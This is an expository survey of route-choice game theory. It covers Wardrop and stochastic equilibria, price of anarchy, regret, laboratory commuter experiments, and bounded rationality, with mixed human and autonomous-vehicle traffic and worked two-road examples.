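# Bounded rationality and differences between human and autonomous drivers in urban route-choice games

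## Route-choice games and the ways drivers can differ

When many people drive through the same city, each driver's travel time depends on which roads the others take. In the simplest case, two roads join a suburb to the city centre, and many commuters choose between them every morning. One road is short but clogs quickly, while the other is longer but has room for more cars. Commuters who expect the short road to be quiet will take it, and if enough of them do, it will be congested. Traffic engineers, economists and computer scientists treat this as a route-choice game, in which each traveller picks a route and the travel time on a road rises with the number of vehicles using it. Many of them call it a "routing game" or "congestion game" instead.

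The standard theory of route choice goes back to a 1952 paper by the traffic researcher John Glen Wardrop. *Wardrop Equilibrium Can Be Boundedly Rational* (Li, Wang and Nie, 2023) cites a well-known textbook's list of what the theory implies: motorists know the travel time on every possible route, always choose correctly, and all behave alike. Real commuters know mainly the roads they have driven, remember some trips better than others, and often keep to a route that is good enough. The economist Herbert Simon called this bounded rationality, meaning choice by an agent with limited information, memory, attention or computation, who need not find the best option. Software chooses the routes of autonomous vehicles (AVs), which may have fewer of these limits, and a single company may pick the routes of thousands of them. Once the AV share (the fraction of all vehicles that are autonomous) rises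 above zero, the drivers in the game are no longer alike, and the theory has to account for which of them gain or lose.

### Equilibrium among many small players

The atomic form of the game has finitely many players, each of whom adds a whole vehicle to the road they choose. The nonatomic form treats traffic as a continuum, like a fluid, in which any one driver is too small to change a travel time. Wardrop had the nonatomic form in mind when he stated his condition, which Li and colleagues quote as "no driver can reduce his journey time by choosing a new route". A traffic pattern that meets this condition is called a user equilibrium, or Wardrop equilibrium. In such a pattern, all the routes in use between the same two points take equally long, and no unused route is faster.

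Real traffic consists of individual cars, so treating it as a fluid needs some justification. *Approximation and Convergence of Large Atomic Congestion Games* (Cominetti, Scarsini and colleagues, 2020) proves that the equilibria of the atomic game converge to the Wardrop equilibrium as the number of players grows and each one's weight shrinks to zero. In its simplest case, drivers choose between two identical roads by tossing a coin. With 1,000 drivers, the number on each road typically differs from 500 by about 16, which is under 2 percent of the traffic, and this percentage falls as the number of drivers grows. The paper also studies a version in which it is uncertain who will drive. In that version, the load on a road remains random even with very many potential drivers, and the equilibrium describes only the average load. This second version seems more realistic, since Thursday-morning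 traffic counts on a Dublin road over two years vary from week to week roughly as it predicts.

A company that routes 300 AVs can split them between the roads, and every vehicle it adds to one road delays others in its own fleet. Game theorists call such a player atomic and splittable. *Routing Game on Parallel Networks* (2018) proves that games among splittable players also approach Wardrop's equilibrium, but only as the players become smaller and more numerous, a condition that a single large fleet does not meet.

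### Two roads and 1,000 vehicles

A numerical example makes the main ideas easier to hold on to. Jamróz, Akman and colleagues (2024), in *Social impact of CAVs* (connected and autonomous vehicles), simulate 1,000 vehicles that must choose between a road A and a road B. If q vehicles take A and the rest take B, the trips last, in minutes,

t_A = 5(1 + (q/500)²)

t_B = 15(1 + ((1,000 − q)/800)²)

On an empty road, the trip takes 5 minutes by A and 15 by B. The numbers 500 and 800 are capacities, and traffic at capacity doubles the empty-road time. With the parameters that *Routing for Traffic Networks with Mixed Autonomy* (Lazar, Coogan and Pedarsani, 2018) gives as typical for this family of formulas, traffic at capacity adds only 15 percent. The example is therefore better for comparing drivers than for predicting travel times in a real city.

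At the user equilibrium both roads take equally long. Writing x for the fraction of vehicles on A, so that q = 1,000x, the condition t_A = t_B becomes

5 + 20x² = 15 + 23.4375(1 − x)²

which rearranges to 3.4375x² − 46.875x + 33.4375 = 0. The only root between 0 and 1 is x ≈ 0.755. So about 755 vehicles take A, about 245 take B, and everybody's trip lasts about 16.4 minutes. The answer survives the return to whole cars: with exactly 755 on A, a driver who changes road in either direction ends up with a slightly longer trip.

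Nobody can do better alone, but the group could do a good deal better. The reason is that drivers ignore the delay they cause. The marginal cost of a vehicle is the extra delay that its presence on a route imposes on all the others, and it equals the number of vehicles on the road multiplied by the rate at which one more vehicle lengthens the trip. For road A this comes to 10(q/500)², or 22.8 minutes at the equilibrium, spread thinly over 755 cars. For road B it is 2.8 minutes. A driver who moved from A to B would lose almost nothing and would save the others about 20 minutes between them. (Many textbooks, among them Boyles, Lownes and Unnikrishnan (2025), in *Transportation Network Analysis*, add the driver's own travel time and call the sum the marginal cost.)

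The system optimum is the traffic pattern with the lowest total travel time over all vehicles. To find it, one equalises the driver's own time plus the marginal cost:

5 + 60x² = 15 + 70.3125(1 − x)²

This gives 10.3125x² − 140.625x + 80.3125 = 0, so x ≈ 0.597. About 597 vehicles now take A, where the trip is 12.1 minutes, and the other 403 take B, where it is 18.8 minutes. The mean is 14.8 minutes. This pattern would not last by itself, because each of the 403 vehicles on B could save more than six minutes by switching.

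The price of anarchy is total travel time at the worst equilibrium divided by total travel time at the system optimum. Here there is only one equilibrium split, and the ratio is 16.4/14.8, or about 1.11. *Price of Anarchy for Non-atomic Congestion Games with Stochastic Demands* (2013) traces the measure to a 1999 paper by Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou on sharing load between machines. If travel time rises linearly with traffic, the ratio cannot exceed 4/3 on any network. For quadratic travel times like those above, the limit is about 1.63. Boyles and colleagues compare these worst cases with studies of the Istanbul and Chicago networks, where total travel time differs by a few percent between the equilibrium and the system optimum, which still adds up to many hours in a large city.

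A toll equal to the marginal cost would lead selfish drivers to the system optimum. Drivers would also reach it if they counted other people's delay as their own, and a manufacturer could in principle program AVs to do so. Yi and Wei (2026), in *Routing Equilibrium in Mixed-Autonomy Traffic Networks with Altruistic Autonomous Agents*, derive conditions under which total travel time falls, rises or stays the same when only some vehicles behave this way. In the two-road example, it stays the same if 200 of the 1,000 vehicles are altruistic AVs. All 200 take B, where they delay others less, but selfish and perfectly informed human drivers move to A in their place until the two travel times are equal again. There are still 755 vehicles on A, and every trip still takes 16.4 minutes. Travel times change only if there are more than 245 altruistic AVs, the number of vehicles that B carried anyway.

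### Why these games look stable

A calculation that finds an equilibrium does not show that drivers would ever get there. For ordinary congestion games there is a reassuring argument, due to the economist Robert Rosenthal in 1973. Add up the travel times on each road as if the cars had arrived one by one:

Φ = t_A(1) + t_A(2) + … + t_A(q) + t_B(1) + t_B(2) + … + t_B(1,000 − q)

where t_A(k) now means the time on A with k vehicles there, and likewise for B. If one driver leaves A for B, the sum loses the last term for A, which is the time that driver had been spending. It gains one new term for B, which is the time the driver now spends. So Φ changes by exactly the driver's own gain or loss. Every switch that helps the person who makes it lowers Φ, there are finitely many ways to arrange the cars, and the switching must therefore stop. Where it stops, nobody can gain by moving.

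Φ is a potential function. Its nonatomic version uses integrals instead of sums. Boyles and colleagues compare this version to potential energy, with traffic settling like a ball at the bottom of a valley.

The argument's weakness is that it assumes drivers switch routes one at a time. If all 1,000 respond at once to yesterday's travel times, traffic never settles into equilibrium. Suppose everyone takes A on Monday. The trip lasts 25 minutes, while the empty route B would have taken 15. On Tuesday everyone takes B and needs 38 minutes, while A would have taken 5, so on Wednesday they all return to A. The economist Martin Beckmann and two co-authors, who introduced the nonatomic potential in 1956, recognized this problem. Li and colleagues report that they thought drivers could reach equilibrium if fewer and fewer of them looked for a better route as time passed. Stability thus depends on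 how drivers learn, which the definition of equilibrium doesn't specify.

### Drivers who misjudge travel times

The most common way to put human error into the game is the logit choice rule. Each driver adds a random error to the travel time of each route and takes the route that then looks best. If the errors are independent and follow a particular bell-like curve, the Gumbel distribution, the fraction of drivers who choose A is

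P_A = exp(−t_A/β) / [exp(−t_A/β) + exp(−t_B/β)]

Here β is the spread of the errors, in minutes. The split depends only on the difference between the two travel times. If B is slower by β minutes, about 2.7 drivers take A for every one who takes B. The rule extends to any number of routes. *DiLLSUE* (2026), which presents software for computing such patterns on large networks, illustrates it with a junction whose three branches have travel costs of 10, 12 and 15 units. With a spread of 2 units, 69 percent of drivers take the first branch, 25 percent the second and 6 percent the third. As the spread shrinks to zero, everyone takes the first.

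In a congested network, drivers' choices both depend on travel times and determine them, so the choices and times must be consistent. In a stochastic user equilibrium, which Carlos Daganzo and Yosef Sheffi introduced in 1977, no driver believes they can do better by switching routes, given errors or personal tastes in how they perceive travel times. For the two roads, with the 5-minute spread that Jamróz and colleagues use by default, the equilibrium is the value of x that the formula returns unchanged. Trying x = 0.67 gives travel times of 13.98 minutes on A and 17.55 on B. The difference divided by 5 is 0.715, for which the formula gives 0.671, close to the value tried. At equilibrium, about 670 vehicles therefore take A, and trips last about 14.0 minutes on A and 17.5 on B.

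| Traffic pattern | Vehicles on A | Minutes on A | Minutes on B | Mean minutes | Relative to system optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User equilibrium | 755 | 16.4 | 16.4 | 16.4 | 1.11 |
| Stochastic user equilibrium, spread 5 | 670 | 14.0 | 17.5 | 15.2 | 1.02 |
| System optimum | 597 | 12.1 | 18.8 | 14.8 | 1.00 |
| Everyone tosses a coin | 500 | 10.0 | 20.9 | 15.4 | 1.04 |

Drivers who make mistakes have shorter trips on average than drivers who make none, and even choosing by coin toss gives shorter average trips than perfect selfish choice. This is partly a coincidence of the numbers used here. When selfish drivers are well informed, 755 of them take A, where 597 would be best. Random error pushes any split towards half and half, which on these roads brings it closer to the best split.

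Errors in drivers' route choices can lengthen the average trip. Suppose one road always takes 10 minutes and another takes 25 minutes multiplied by the fraction of drivers using it. At the user equilibrium, 40 percent of drivers take the second road and every trip takes 10 minutes, although the optimum would put only 20 percent there. Error moves the share on the second road towards one half, which makes that road more crowded. If the errors have a spread of 5 minutes, the mean trip rises to about 10.5 minutes.

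Errors that lean one way have a more regular effect. Sekar, Zheng and colleagues (2017), in *Uncertainty in Multi-Commodity Routing Networks*, found that congestion falls when drivers overestimate the delay from congestion and rises when they underestimate it. If every driver choosing between roads A and B trebled the congestion part of the travel time, their choices would produce the system optimum. If everyone halved it, all 1,000 would take A and the trip would last 25 minutes. Outside such cases, little can be said in general. Meir and Parkes (2014), in *Playing the Wrong Game*, conclude that drivers' biases can harm or improve overall welfare, and put limits on the damage that depend on the average or the largest bias. *When Does Diversity of User Preferences Improve Outcomes in Selfish Routing?* (2017) also finds "no unique answer" for populations that differ in how they weigh time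 against money or against reliability.

A spread of 5 minutes in the logit rule is large, because it means the error on each road has a standard deviation of about 6.4 minutes, on trips of around 15 minutes. The same formula can also describe drivers who know the travel times exactly but care about other things too, such as comfort or scenery. In that case, the drivers on the slower road have made no mistake, and better information would not change their choice.

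### Regret

Equilibrium describes one morning. For drivers who repeat the choice, researchers often use a measure that looks back over many. A driver's regret is how much better they would have done, over a period, by always taking the best single route. Over T days,

regret = Σ (time on the route taken on day d) − min over routes r of Σ (time on route r on day d)

with both sums running from d = 1 to d = T.

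Regret is measured against the best fixed route, not the fastest route on each day. Suppose route A takes 10 and 20 minutes on alternate days, and route B takes 20 and 10. Taking the same route every day averages 15 minutes. A driver who always picked the slower one has a regret of 5 minutes a day, and a driver who always picked the faster one has negative regret. The comparison uses the recorded times and ignores the second or two that one more car would have added.

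At the user equilibrium, every driver's regret is zero. In the stochastic equilibrium above, a driver who takes B every day accumulates about 70 minutes of regret over 20 working days. Drivers on B have even more regret at the system optimum, 6.7 minutes a day, so low regret among drivers does not show that a city's roads are working well. A learning rule has "no regret" if its average daily regret shrinks towards zero over time, however the other drivers behave. Adaptive regret is measured over every stretch of days within the period as well as over the whole period.

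Regret in the mathematical sense involves no feelings, so software can have it. Psychologists and economists have a separate regret theory, in which people anticipate how unpleasant it would be to have chosen wrongly and choose so as to avoid that feeling. Such a driver might take a slower but predictable road for peace of mind, and could build up a good deal of mathematical regret by doing so.

### How human and autonomous drivers can differ

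Drivers in a game may differ in tolerance as well as in perception error. Some change route to save a minute, while others have an indifference band, an amount of extra time they accept before looking for a better route.

Memory and learning rate govern what a driver makes of experience. In the model of Jamróz and colleagues each human driver carries an estimate for each road and corrects it after every trip:

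new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × latest travel time

The learning rate α is the weight given to the newest experience. At their value of 0.2, an old estimate keeps only about half its weight after three more trips on the same road. In this formula α sets both how fast drivers learn and how fast they forget, but other models separate the two. They may also vary how strongly drivers shift towards the road that has looked faster. Such details can determine where traffic ends up. Most models average drivers' past travel times. Li and colleagues prove that if drivers instead add them up and choose by the logit rule, then under mild conditions they eventually reach the exact user equilibrium from any starting point, even though their choices on each day are imperfect.

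Drivers can differ in both information and foresight. A commuter who learns only from experience finds out nothing about the road they didn't take, so one bad morning on road B can lead them to avoid it for weeks. A navigation service can tell them what traffic was like on B. Foresight means knowing what other drivers are about to do. Jamróz and colleagues give their fleet operator perfect foresight, so it knows how many human drivers will take each road that day before it sends out any vehicles. The human drivers take whichever road looks best to them that morning. This assumption favors the fleet, and the researchers acknowledge that real operators will not have such precise information and that real commuters may have more than the simulated ones.

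Central coordination differs in kind from better data, longer memory and faster computation, which a private car minimising its own travel time, or even a person with a good phone, could have. A coordinated fleet has one objective for many vehicles, so it can send some of them on slower trips to benefit the others. It matters a great deal whether "autonomous" in a given study means a better-informed individual or a member of such a fleet, because the individual is still a small player in Wardrop's game, while the fleet member is part of a large one.

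AVs may also differ from human drivers in how they drive. They react faster, so they can follow one another more closely and a road can carry more of them. This is a gain on a single road, but selfish routing can waste it on a network. Lazar and colleagues describe two roads, one with a fixed travel time and one that only human-driven cars congest. The best plan keeps human drivers off the second road and lets AVs use it freely, but selfish human drivers go there anyway, and the price of anarchy can be arbitrarily large, depending on the numbers chosen. Their companion paper, *The price of anarchy for transportation networks with mixed autonomy* (2018), shows that the price of anarchy is bounded if travel times rise linearly with traffic and the capacity advantage of AVs stays below a factor of four on every road. Total delay can also rise as AVs are introduced. In one network in *How Will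 the Presence of Autonomous Vehicles Affect the Equilibrium State* (2019), AVs save space only on a connecting road in the middle, and raising their share from zero to 10 percent increases total delay from 504.3 to 518.6. This is a form of Braess's paradox, in which extra capacity on one link draws drivers into a pattern that is worse for all of them. The same paper proves that total delay cannot rise in this way if all traffic has the same origin and destination and AVs save the same proportion of space on every road. Jamróz and colleagues avoid the issue by having AVs drive exactly as people do, so any change in their travel times comes from route choice alone.

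## Commuters in laboratory route-choice experiments

Wardrop's condition describes drivers who already know every travel time. Researchers test how close real people come to it by paying them to play route-choice games in which shorter trips earn more money. In *Commuters route choice behaviour*, Selten, Chmura and colleagues (2007) had groups of 18 students at the University of Bonn choose between two roads 200 times in a row. Several later experiments copied this one.

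### The Bonn experiments

With n_M people on the main road and n_S on the side road, the trips lasted, in what can be thought of as minutes,

t_M = 6 + 2n_M

t_S = 12 + 3n_S

At the user equilibrium, 12 people take the main road and 6 the side road, and every trip lasts 30 minutes. The students did not know these formulas, only that the main road was faster if equal numbers took each road. In each round a student earned 40 points minus the travel time, so 10 points at equilibrium, and a point was worth 0.015 Deutschmarks. The students saw the travel time on the road they had taken, and in six of the twelve sessions they also saw the time on the other road.

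In equilibrium, 6 of the 18 students take the side road, and there are 18,564 ways to choose those 6. The students could not talk to each other, but the median number on the side road was 6 in every session. The number kept fluctuating until the end, with a standard deviation between 1.53 and 1.94 in all 12 sessions. Each extra driver adds 3 minutes to the side-road trip, so a typical fluctuation changed that trip by about five minutes.

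The students may just have been choosing at random. In one equilibrium, everyone does this, taking the main road with a probability of 0.682 in every round. The table compares this equilibrium with the sessions and with a learning simulation that Selten and his co-authors fitted to the session data.

| | Mean number on side road | Standard deviation | Road changes per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students who saw one travel time | 5.98 | 1.78 | 4.8 |
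| Students who saw both travel times | 6.06 | 1.67 | 4.3 |
| Fixed equilibrium | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Random equilibrium | 5.72 | 1.98 | 7.8 |
| Learning simulation | 5.88 | 1.65 | 5.2 |

All five rows have nearly the same mean, so matching the average flow is only a weak test of a model. The rows differ in the other columns. Random choosers would change roads 72 percent more often than the students did, so the students tended to stay on the same road.

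Seeing both travel times made traffic a little steadier. Selten and colleagues suggest that students who saw only one sometimes switched to find out how long the other road took. Total travel time in this game is 756 − 66n_S + 5n_S². With the observed means and standard deviations, the average trip took about 30.9 minutes when students saw one travel time and 30.8 when they saw both. The fluctuations added less than a minute to each student's average trip, and the extra information saved less than ten seconds.

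### Switching after bad trips and after good ones

After a slow trip, a driver may switch roads, expecting the first to stay crowded the next day. Selten and colleagues call this a direct response. A driver with a contrary response stays after a slow trip, expecting others to leave the road, and switches after a fast one, expecting others to join it.

To measure the tendency, they counted how often each student changed roads (c) or stayed (s) after a payoff below 10 (−) or above 10 (+), and computed

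Q = (c₋s₊ − c₊s₋) / (c₋s₊ + c₊s₋)

which runs from −1 for purely contrary to +1 for purely direct behaviour. Take a student who switches after 30 of 80 bad trips and after 10 of 80 good ones. Then Q = (30 × 70 − 10 × 50)/(30 × 70 + 10 × 50), or about 0.62. With cut-offs at plus and minus 0.5, 44 percent of the students were direct responders, 14 percent were contrary and 42 percent were neither. Four students, whom this count leaves out, never changed roads at all.

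In every session, the students who changed roads more often tended to earn less. The direction of the response may matter too. In the simulated commuting experiment described in *Contrarians do better*, most participants again responded directly, but contrarians had shorter trips on average. This makes sense while contrarians are a minority, because they use the road that the direct responders have just left, but the advantage would disappear if everybody became contrary.

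AI agents and people may respond to the same warning in opposite ways. *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026) compares people, AI agents and mixed groups on two identical roads. The average trip lasts 60 + 160(p − ½)², where p is the share of travellers on one of the roads, so it gets longer as the split becomes more uneven. A few AI agents among many people could even out the traffic, but a large majority of them could keep the busier road overloaded.

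It is less clear where the response types come from. In the learning simulation, every player has four options: main road, side road, direct response and contrary response. Players choose each option with a probability proportional to its weight, and a positive payoff is added to the weight of the option that earned it. All players start with the same weights but drift into different habits, because they use an option more if it happens to earn payoffs early. Real students may also have arrived with such habits. The simulation fits the sessions well, but this is not independent evidence, since the researchers tried 12,100 sets of starting weights and kept the only one that matched the sessions on all six of their measures. The simulated players also ignore the travel time on the other road, so the simulation cannot account for the effect of showing it to the students.

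### Inertia that depends on the road

Like the Bonn students, participants in a larger set of experiments in China were reluctant to switch roads. In *Investigating day-to-day route choices based on multi-scenario laboratory experiments. Part I*, Qi, Jia and colleagues (2023) recruited 312 students at Tianjin University for eight scenarios with two or three roads. Most sessions had groups of 16 or 24 playing 75 to 110 rounds, and everyone saw the travel times on all roads. Again, average flows were close to equilibrium but kept fluctuating.

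In one scenario, 16 people chose between a larger road, with a travel time of 10 + 4n, and a smaller one, with 24 + 6n. At equilibrium 11 people take the larger road and 5 the smaller, and both trips last 54 minutes. Suppose that this was yesterday's traffic. If drivers are perfectly rational, nobody switches today. Under the logit rule half the people on each road switch, because the rule compares travel times afresh each day and takes no account of where a driver was the day before. The students did neither. (The middle row below follows from the curves that the researchers fitted, and the other two are observed averages.)

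| Yesterday's trip | Larger road: share who switched | Smaller road: share who switched |
|---|---|---|
| 20 minutes faster than on the other road | 12% | 29% |
| Equally long | 17% | 33% |
| 20 minutes slower than on the other road | 27% | 48% |

People responded weakly to travel times. Nearly three quarters of those on the larger road stayed there after a trip 20 minutes slower than on the other road, and some people left a road that had just been 20 minutes faster.

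The two columns differ partly because, for the split to stay near 11 and 5, about equal numbers must leave each road, and two people are a much larger share of 5 than of 11. The difference therefore does not prove that anyone liked the larger road. However, a model that gives both roads the same switching rate when their travel times are equal does not fit these results, because it moves people towards an even split, whereas the students' average split stayed close to 11 and 5.

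Qi and colleagues repaired the logit model by splitting the decision into two steps. First, only some of the people on each road reconsider their choice, and this share differs between roads. Those who reconsider then choose by the logit rule, but with each road's travel time scaled down according to how attractive the road is. In the fitted model for the scenario above, 45 percent of the people on the larger road and 60 percent of those on the smaller road reconsider in each round. When both trips take 54 minutes, about 39 percent of those who reconsider pick the smaller road. So 0.45 × 0.39, or about 17 percent, leave the larger road, and 0.60 × 0.61, or about 36 percent, leave the smaller one, which is close to what the students did.

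The revised model had an error in average flows of 0.4 percent in this scenario, compared with 14.5 percent for a model in which all roads have the same inertia. It was no more accurate when the two roads were identical. With three roads, differences in inertia were not enough, and the model also needed the scaled travel times. The revised model was also more accurate on the quarter of the data that the researchers had held back, and on an earlier experiment by another team.

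Why people stay is harder to establish, because laziness, an indifference band, or a calculated guess that others will leave would each produce inertia. Qi and colleagues suspect that people dislike roads with unpredictable travel times, because these times varied more on the less attractive roads in their scenarios. But those roads also had less capacity, so each extra car added more delay, and the experiments cannot separate the two explanations.

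The repaired model still had one fault. Its flows settled down, while the students' flows kept fluctuating. At a switching rate of 17 percent, the model assumes that exactly 17 percent of people switch. *Investigating and modeling day-to-day route choices based on laboratory experiments. Part II* (2023) instead gives each person an independent 17 percent chance of switching. In groups this small, chance alone keeps the flows changing throughout the game, and Part I had already found that simulations of this kind match the observed spread of flows well. Such a model can produce the fluctuations without assuming that anyone is confused or trying to outguess the others.

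### One choice a day for 26 days

Laboratory experiments can run through 100 "days" in an hour or two. In *Exploration of day-to-day route choice models by a virtual experiment*, Ye, Xiao and Yang (2018) instead had 268 people, mostly students, make one choice per calendar day for 26 days through the messaging app WeChat. Each morning the participants saw the previous day's travel times on three routes, and they had until nine in the evening to choose. Those who had picked the fastest route shared a reward averaging one yuan each. At equilibrium, about 89 people would take each route and every trip would last 142 minutes. Fluctuations in traffic shrank over the month, and the researchers stopped once traffic was close to equilibrium, so it is unknown whether it would have stayed there.

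They tested five standard models of how traffic adjusts from one day to the next. In one, the number of people who switch from a slower route to a faster one is proportional to the number on the slower route multiplied by the difference in travel time. None of the five could reproduce the fluctuations when run through the whole month. The models did better when given the actual flows and travel times for each day, predicting the number of people on a route the next day to within 20 in 83 to 94 percent of cases.

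Ye and colleagues also looked for three behaviors that the models leave out. They found no preference for particular routes. Sensitivity to travel time seemed to decline over the month under one of the original models and a modified version of another, but not under the rest. Signs that people learned from earlier days appeared under only one model. Conclusions about how people change over time therefore depended on which model the researchers assumed.

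The missing preference does not necessarily contradict the Tianjin results. In this game, each route has the same number of people at equilibrium, and people on every route can switch at the same rate without disturbing it. The payment may also have mattered, since only people on the fastest route earned anything.

Individual records give better evidence that people change their behavior. *Aligning LLM agents with human learning and adjustment behavior* (2025) describes a 160-round game in which at least six of the 15 participants substantially changed their pattern of choices. Neither a model fitted to the group's average nor one that gives each person a fixed personality would capture this.

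### When more information does not help

Showing the Bonn students a second travel time helped slightly. Other kinds of information have had larger effects, some helpful and some harmful. Knorr, Chmura and Schreckenberg (2014), in *Route choice in the presence of a toll road*, again used groups of 18 with an equilibrium of 12 and 6, this time between a free road and a toll road. When participants had information only from past rounds, the number on the free road had a standard deviation of 2.17. When everyone could see the others' intended choices and then revise their own, it fell to 1.75. When participants had to pay six euro cents to do this, only two or three per round did, and with fewer people revising, the standard deviation fell further, to 1.44.

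Information that arrives during a trip also changes how people decide. *Statistical Inference of Day-to-Day Traffic Dynamics* (2026) fits a learning model to data from another laboratory experiment. The model accounts for most of the variation when travellers commit to a route before setting out, but it does not capture their behaviour well when they receive information on the way.

*Coordination behavior in travel mode choice* (Zhang, Hess, Hancock and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which more information made the group worse off. Participants repeatedly chose between an autonomous vehicle (AV) and a human-driven one. Each AV benefited other travellers, while each human-driven car made them worse off. When participants saw only the payoff of the vehicle they had chosen, the number choosing AVs was close to equilibrium. When they saw both payoffs, the number was consistently below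 equilibrium, and total welfare was lower. Because participants chose vehicles rather than routes, the results do not directly show how people would share the roads with AVs.

The researchers attribute this partly to fairness. An earlier experiment by another team, reported in *Mode choice between autonomous vehicles and manually-driven vehicles* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2022), also found that fewer people chose AVs under full information, and its costs show how fairness could have this effect. Fifteen people share one road, on which AVs reduce congestion but cost more to use. In one equilibrium, nine people take AVs at a cost of 39 each and six drive themselves at a cost of 35. An AV passenger who switched to driving would face a cost of 40, so switching does not help. But a passenger who can see the drivers' lower cost may resent it and switch anyway. Costs are equal only when five people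 take AVs, and everyone's cost is then 55. In the 2026 experiment, some participants cared about equal payoffs and others about their own, and the group ended up between the equal-payoff split and the equilibrium.

### From 18 students to a city

A simulation of human drivers alongside AVs needs to reproduce more than the correct average flow of human traffic. Simulated drivers should switch roads about as often as real ones, be more likely to stay on some roads than on others, and include some who leave a road after a good trip. Their behaviour should also depend on the information they can see. If the model omits these patterns, the simulated drivers will be either steadier or more responsive than real ones, and the AV fleet's measured advantage will be wrong.

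Laboratory numbers do not carry over easily to a city, and fluctuations are the clearest example. Independent choices largely average out in a big crowd, as with the 1,000 coin-tossing drivers earlier. If the Bonn game had 18,000 players instead of 18, the standard deviation on the side road would grow only with the square root of the number of players, to about 54 people out of 6,000, which drivers would hardly notice. Larger swings would need a common cause, such as a traffic bulletin that sends everyone the same way. They can also come without warning, as on the ninth day of the WeChat experiment, when a crowd moved to one route at once and Ye and colleagues could not explain why.

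The stakes are small, too. A Bonn student whose trip took five minutes longer lost 0.075 Deutsche Marks, and had about 27 seconds for each round. Paying participants is still better than asking people what they would do. A company that ran a German toll road told Knorr and colleagues that far fewer drivers used it than surveys had suggested. But participants spend money the experimenters gave them, while real commuters lose their own time. Most participants are also students, and only 136 of the 312 in Tianjin had a driving licence.

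The roads are also simpler than real ones. In most of these games, each extra car adds the same delay, whereas real traffic can break down suddenly once a road is nearly full, as Knorr and colleagues point out. Experimenters give participants two or three routes to choose from and often show them the travel times on all of them. A commuter in a real city may not know that a faster route exists, and only field measurements, such as those of commuters' regret in Singapore, can detect this kind of error.

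## Drivers who settle for a good-enough route

Students in the Tianjin experiments may have stayed on a slow road because they thought it was good enough. Herbert Simon named this "satisficing" in the 1950s. A person who satisfices sets an aspiration level and accepts any option that meets it, even if a better one exists. If nothing meets the level, the person lowers it. A commuter who decides this way does not have to compare every route each morning.

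Mahmassani and Chang applied the idea to commuting in 1987, modeling when commuters leave home to travel on a road with a single bottleneck. Han, Szeto and Friesz (2015), in *Formulation, existence, and computation of boundedly rational dynamic user equilibrium*, trace the term "indifference band" to this work, where it meant a range of travel costs within which commuters have no reason to change their plans. In a series of experiments in the 1990s, participants chose departure times and routes in a traffic simulator. Di (2014) reports in *Boundedly Rational User Equilibrium* that participants minded arriving late more than arriving early, and that they switched to a faster route only if it saved them more than a certain amount of time.

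### A range of equilibria instead of one

For route choice, let ε be the width of the indifference band in minutes. Traffic is in a boundedly rational user equilibrium if, between any two places, every route r in use satisfies

t_r ≤ t_min + ε

where t_min is the travel time on the fastest route. With ε = 0 this is Wardrop's condition. Some researchers express the tolerance as a fraction κ of the travel time instead, so that the condition becomes t_r ≤ (1 + κ) t_min.

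Suppose the 1,000 drivers on roads A and B all have a band of two minutes. The limits of what they accept are the splits at which A is exactly two minutes faster or two minutes slower than B:

3.4375x² − 46.875x + 31.4375 = 0, so x ≈ 0.707

3.4375x² − 46.875x + 35.4375 = 0, so x ≈ 0.803

Any split with about 707 to 803 vehicles on A is therefore an equilibrium. At the lower limit, trips take 15.0 minutes on A and 17.0 on B, with a mean of 15.6. At the upper limit, they take 17.9 minutes on A and 15.9 on B, with a mean of 17.5. The same calculation for other bands gives the following ranges.

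| Indifference band | Vehicles on A | Shortest mean trip (minutes) | Longest mean trip (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 755 | 16.4 | 16.4 |
| 1 minute | 731 to 779 | 16.0 | 16.9 |
| 2 minutes | 707 to 803 | 15.6 | 17.5 |
| 5 minutes | 636 to 876 | 14.9 | 19.7 |
| 10 minutes | 520 to 1,000 | 14.8 | 25.0 |

Selfish, well-informed drivers overcrowd A, so tolerance for a slower route shortens the average trip if it keeps some of them on B and lengthens it if it keeps even more of them on A. The average cannot fall below the system optimum of 14.8 minutes, and the split that achieves it becomes an equilibrium once the tolerance band reaches 6.7 minutes. The worst possible average keeps rising as the band widens, until all 1,000 vehicles are on A. On two identical roads, tolerance cannot shorten the average trip and may lengthen it, because the user equilibrium is an even split, which is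 already optimal.

A range of equilibria makes traffic harder to predict. The logit model also describes imperfect drivers, but it gives each route a probability and so predicts a single split for these two roads. The indifference band determines only which splits can last, and which of them occurs depends on where traffic started. If A closes for repairs, all 1,000 vehicles use B, which then takes 38 minutes. When A reopens, drivers gradually return to it as long as it saves them more than two minutes, and they stop switching when about 707 are on A. If everyone starts on A instead, drivers leave until about 803 remain. The average trip differs by almost two minutes between the two cases, even though the roads and drivers are the same.

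Larger networks are more complicated. Han and colleagues model departure times as well as routes, and show how to find infinitely many other equilibria close to a given one. Di shows that the set of equilibria is generally not convex, so a traffic pattern halfway between two equilibria may not be an equilibrium. A wider band can also lead drivers to use new routes. If a third road between the suburb and the centre took 20 minutes even when empty, nobody would use it until the band reached about 3.6 minutes.

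To judge whether a new road will help, a planner has to decide which equilibria to compare. In the two-road example, an improvement that cut the travel time at user equilibrium by half a minute could easily be masked by a range of almost two minutes. Di studies this problem for Braess's paradox, in which a new road makes everyone's trip longer, and finds that bounded rationality may make the paradox worse.

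Tolerance has one mathematical advantage. Some models of traffic over a day have no exact equilibrium, or none that anyone can prove exists, but Han and colleagues prove that boundedly rational equilibria exist under weaker conditions.

### The price of satisficing

Takalloo and Kwon (2019), in *On the Price of Satisficing in Network User Equilibria*, measure the harm tolerance can do as the price of satisficing, which is total travel time at the worst boundedly rational equilibrium divided by total travel time at the user equilibrium. For the two roads and a two-minute band, it is 17.5/16.4, or about 1.07. The price of anarchy instead divides by total travel time at the system optimum. Because the price of satisficing counts only the worst case, it does not capture cases where tolerance shortens trips.

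Their bound uses the fractional tolerance κ. If the travel time on each road is a polynomial of degree n in the amount of traffic, with no negative coefficients, then the price of satisficing is at most

(1 + κ)^(n+1)

To prove the bound, Takalloo and Kwon show that tolerant drivers spend no more time in total than perfectly rational drivers would on the same network with 1 + κ times the demand. At that demand, there are 1 + κ times as many vehicles, and each trip takes at most (1 + κ)^n times as long. Multiplying the two factors gives the bound, (1 + κ)^(n+1).

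The first step requires, roughly, that κ be small compared with how steeply travel times rise with traffic. By an earlier theorem, the bound also holds for large tolerances, starting at 73 percent when n = 2 and at about 50 percent when n = 4. Between these two ranges, only a looser bound is certain.

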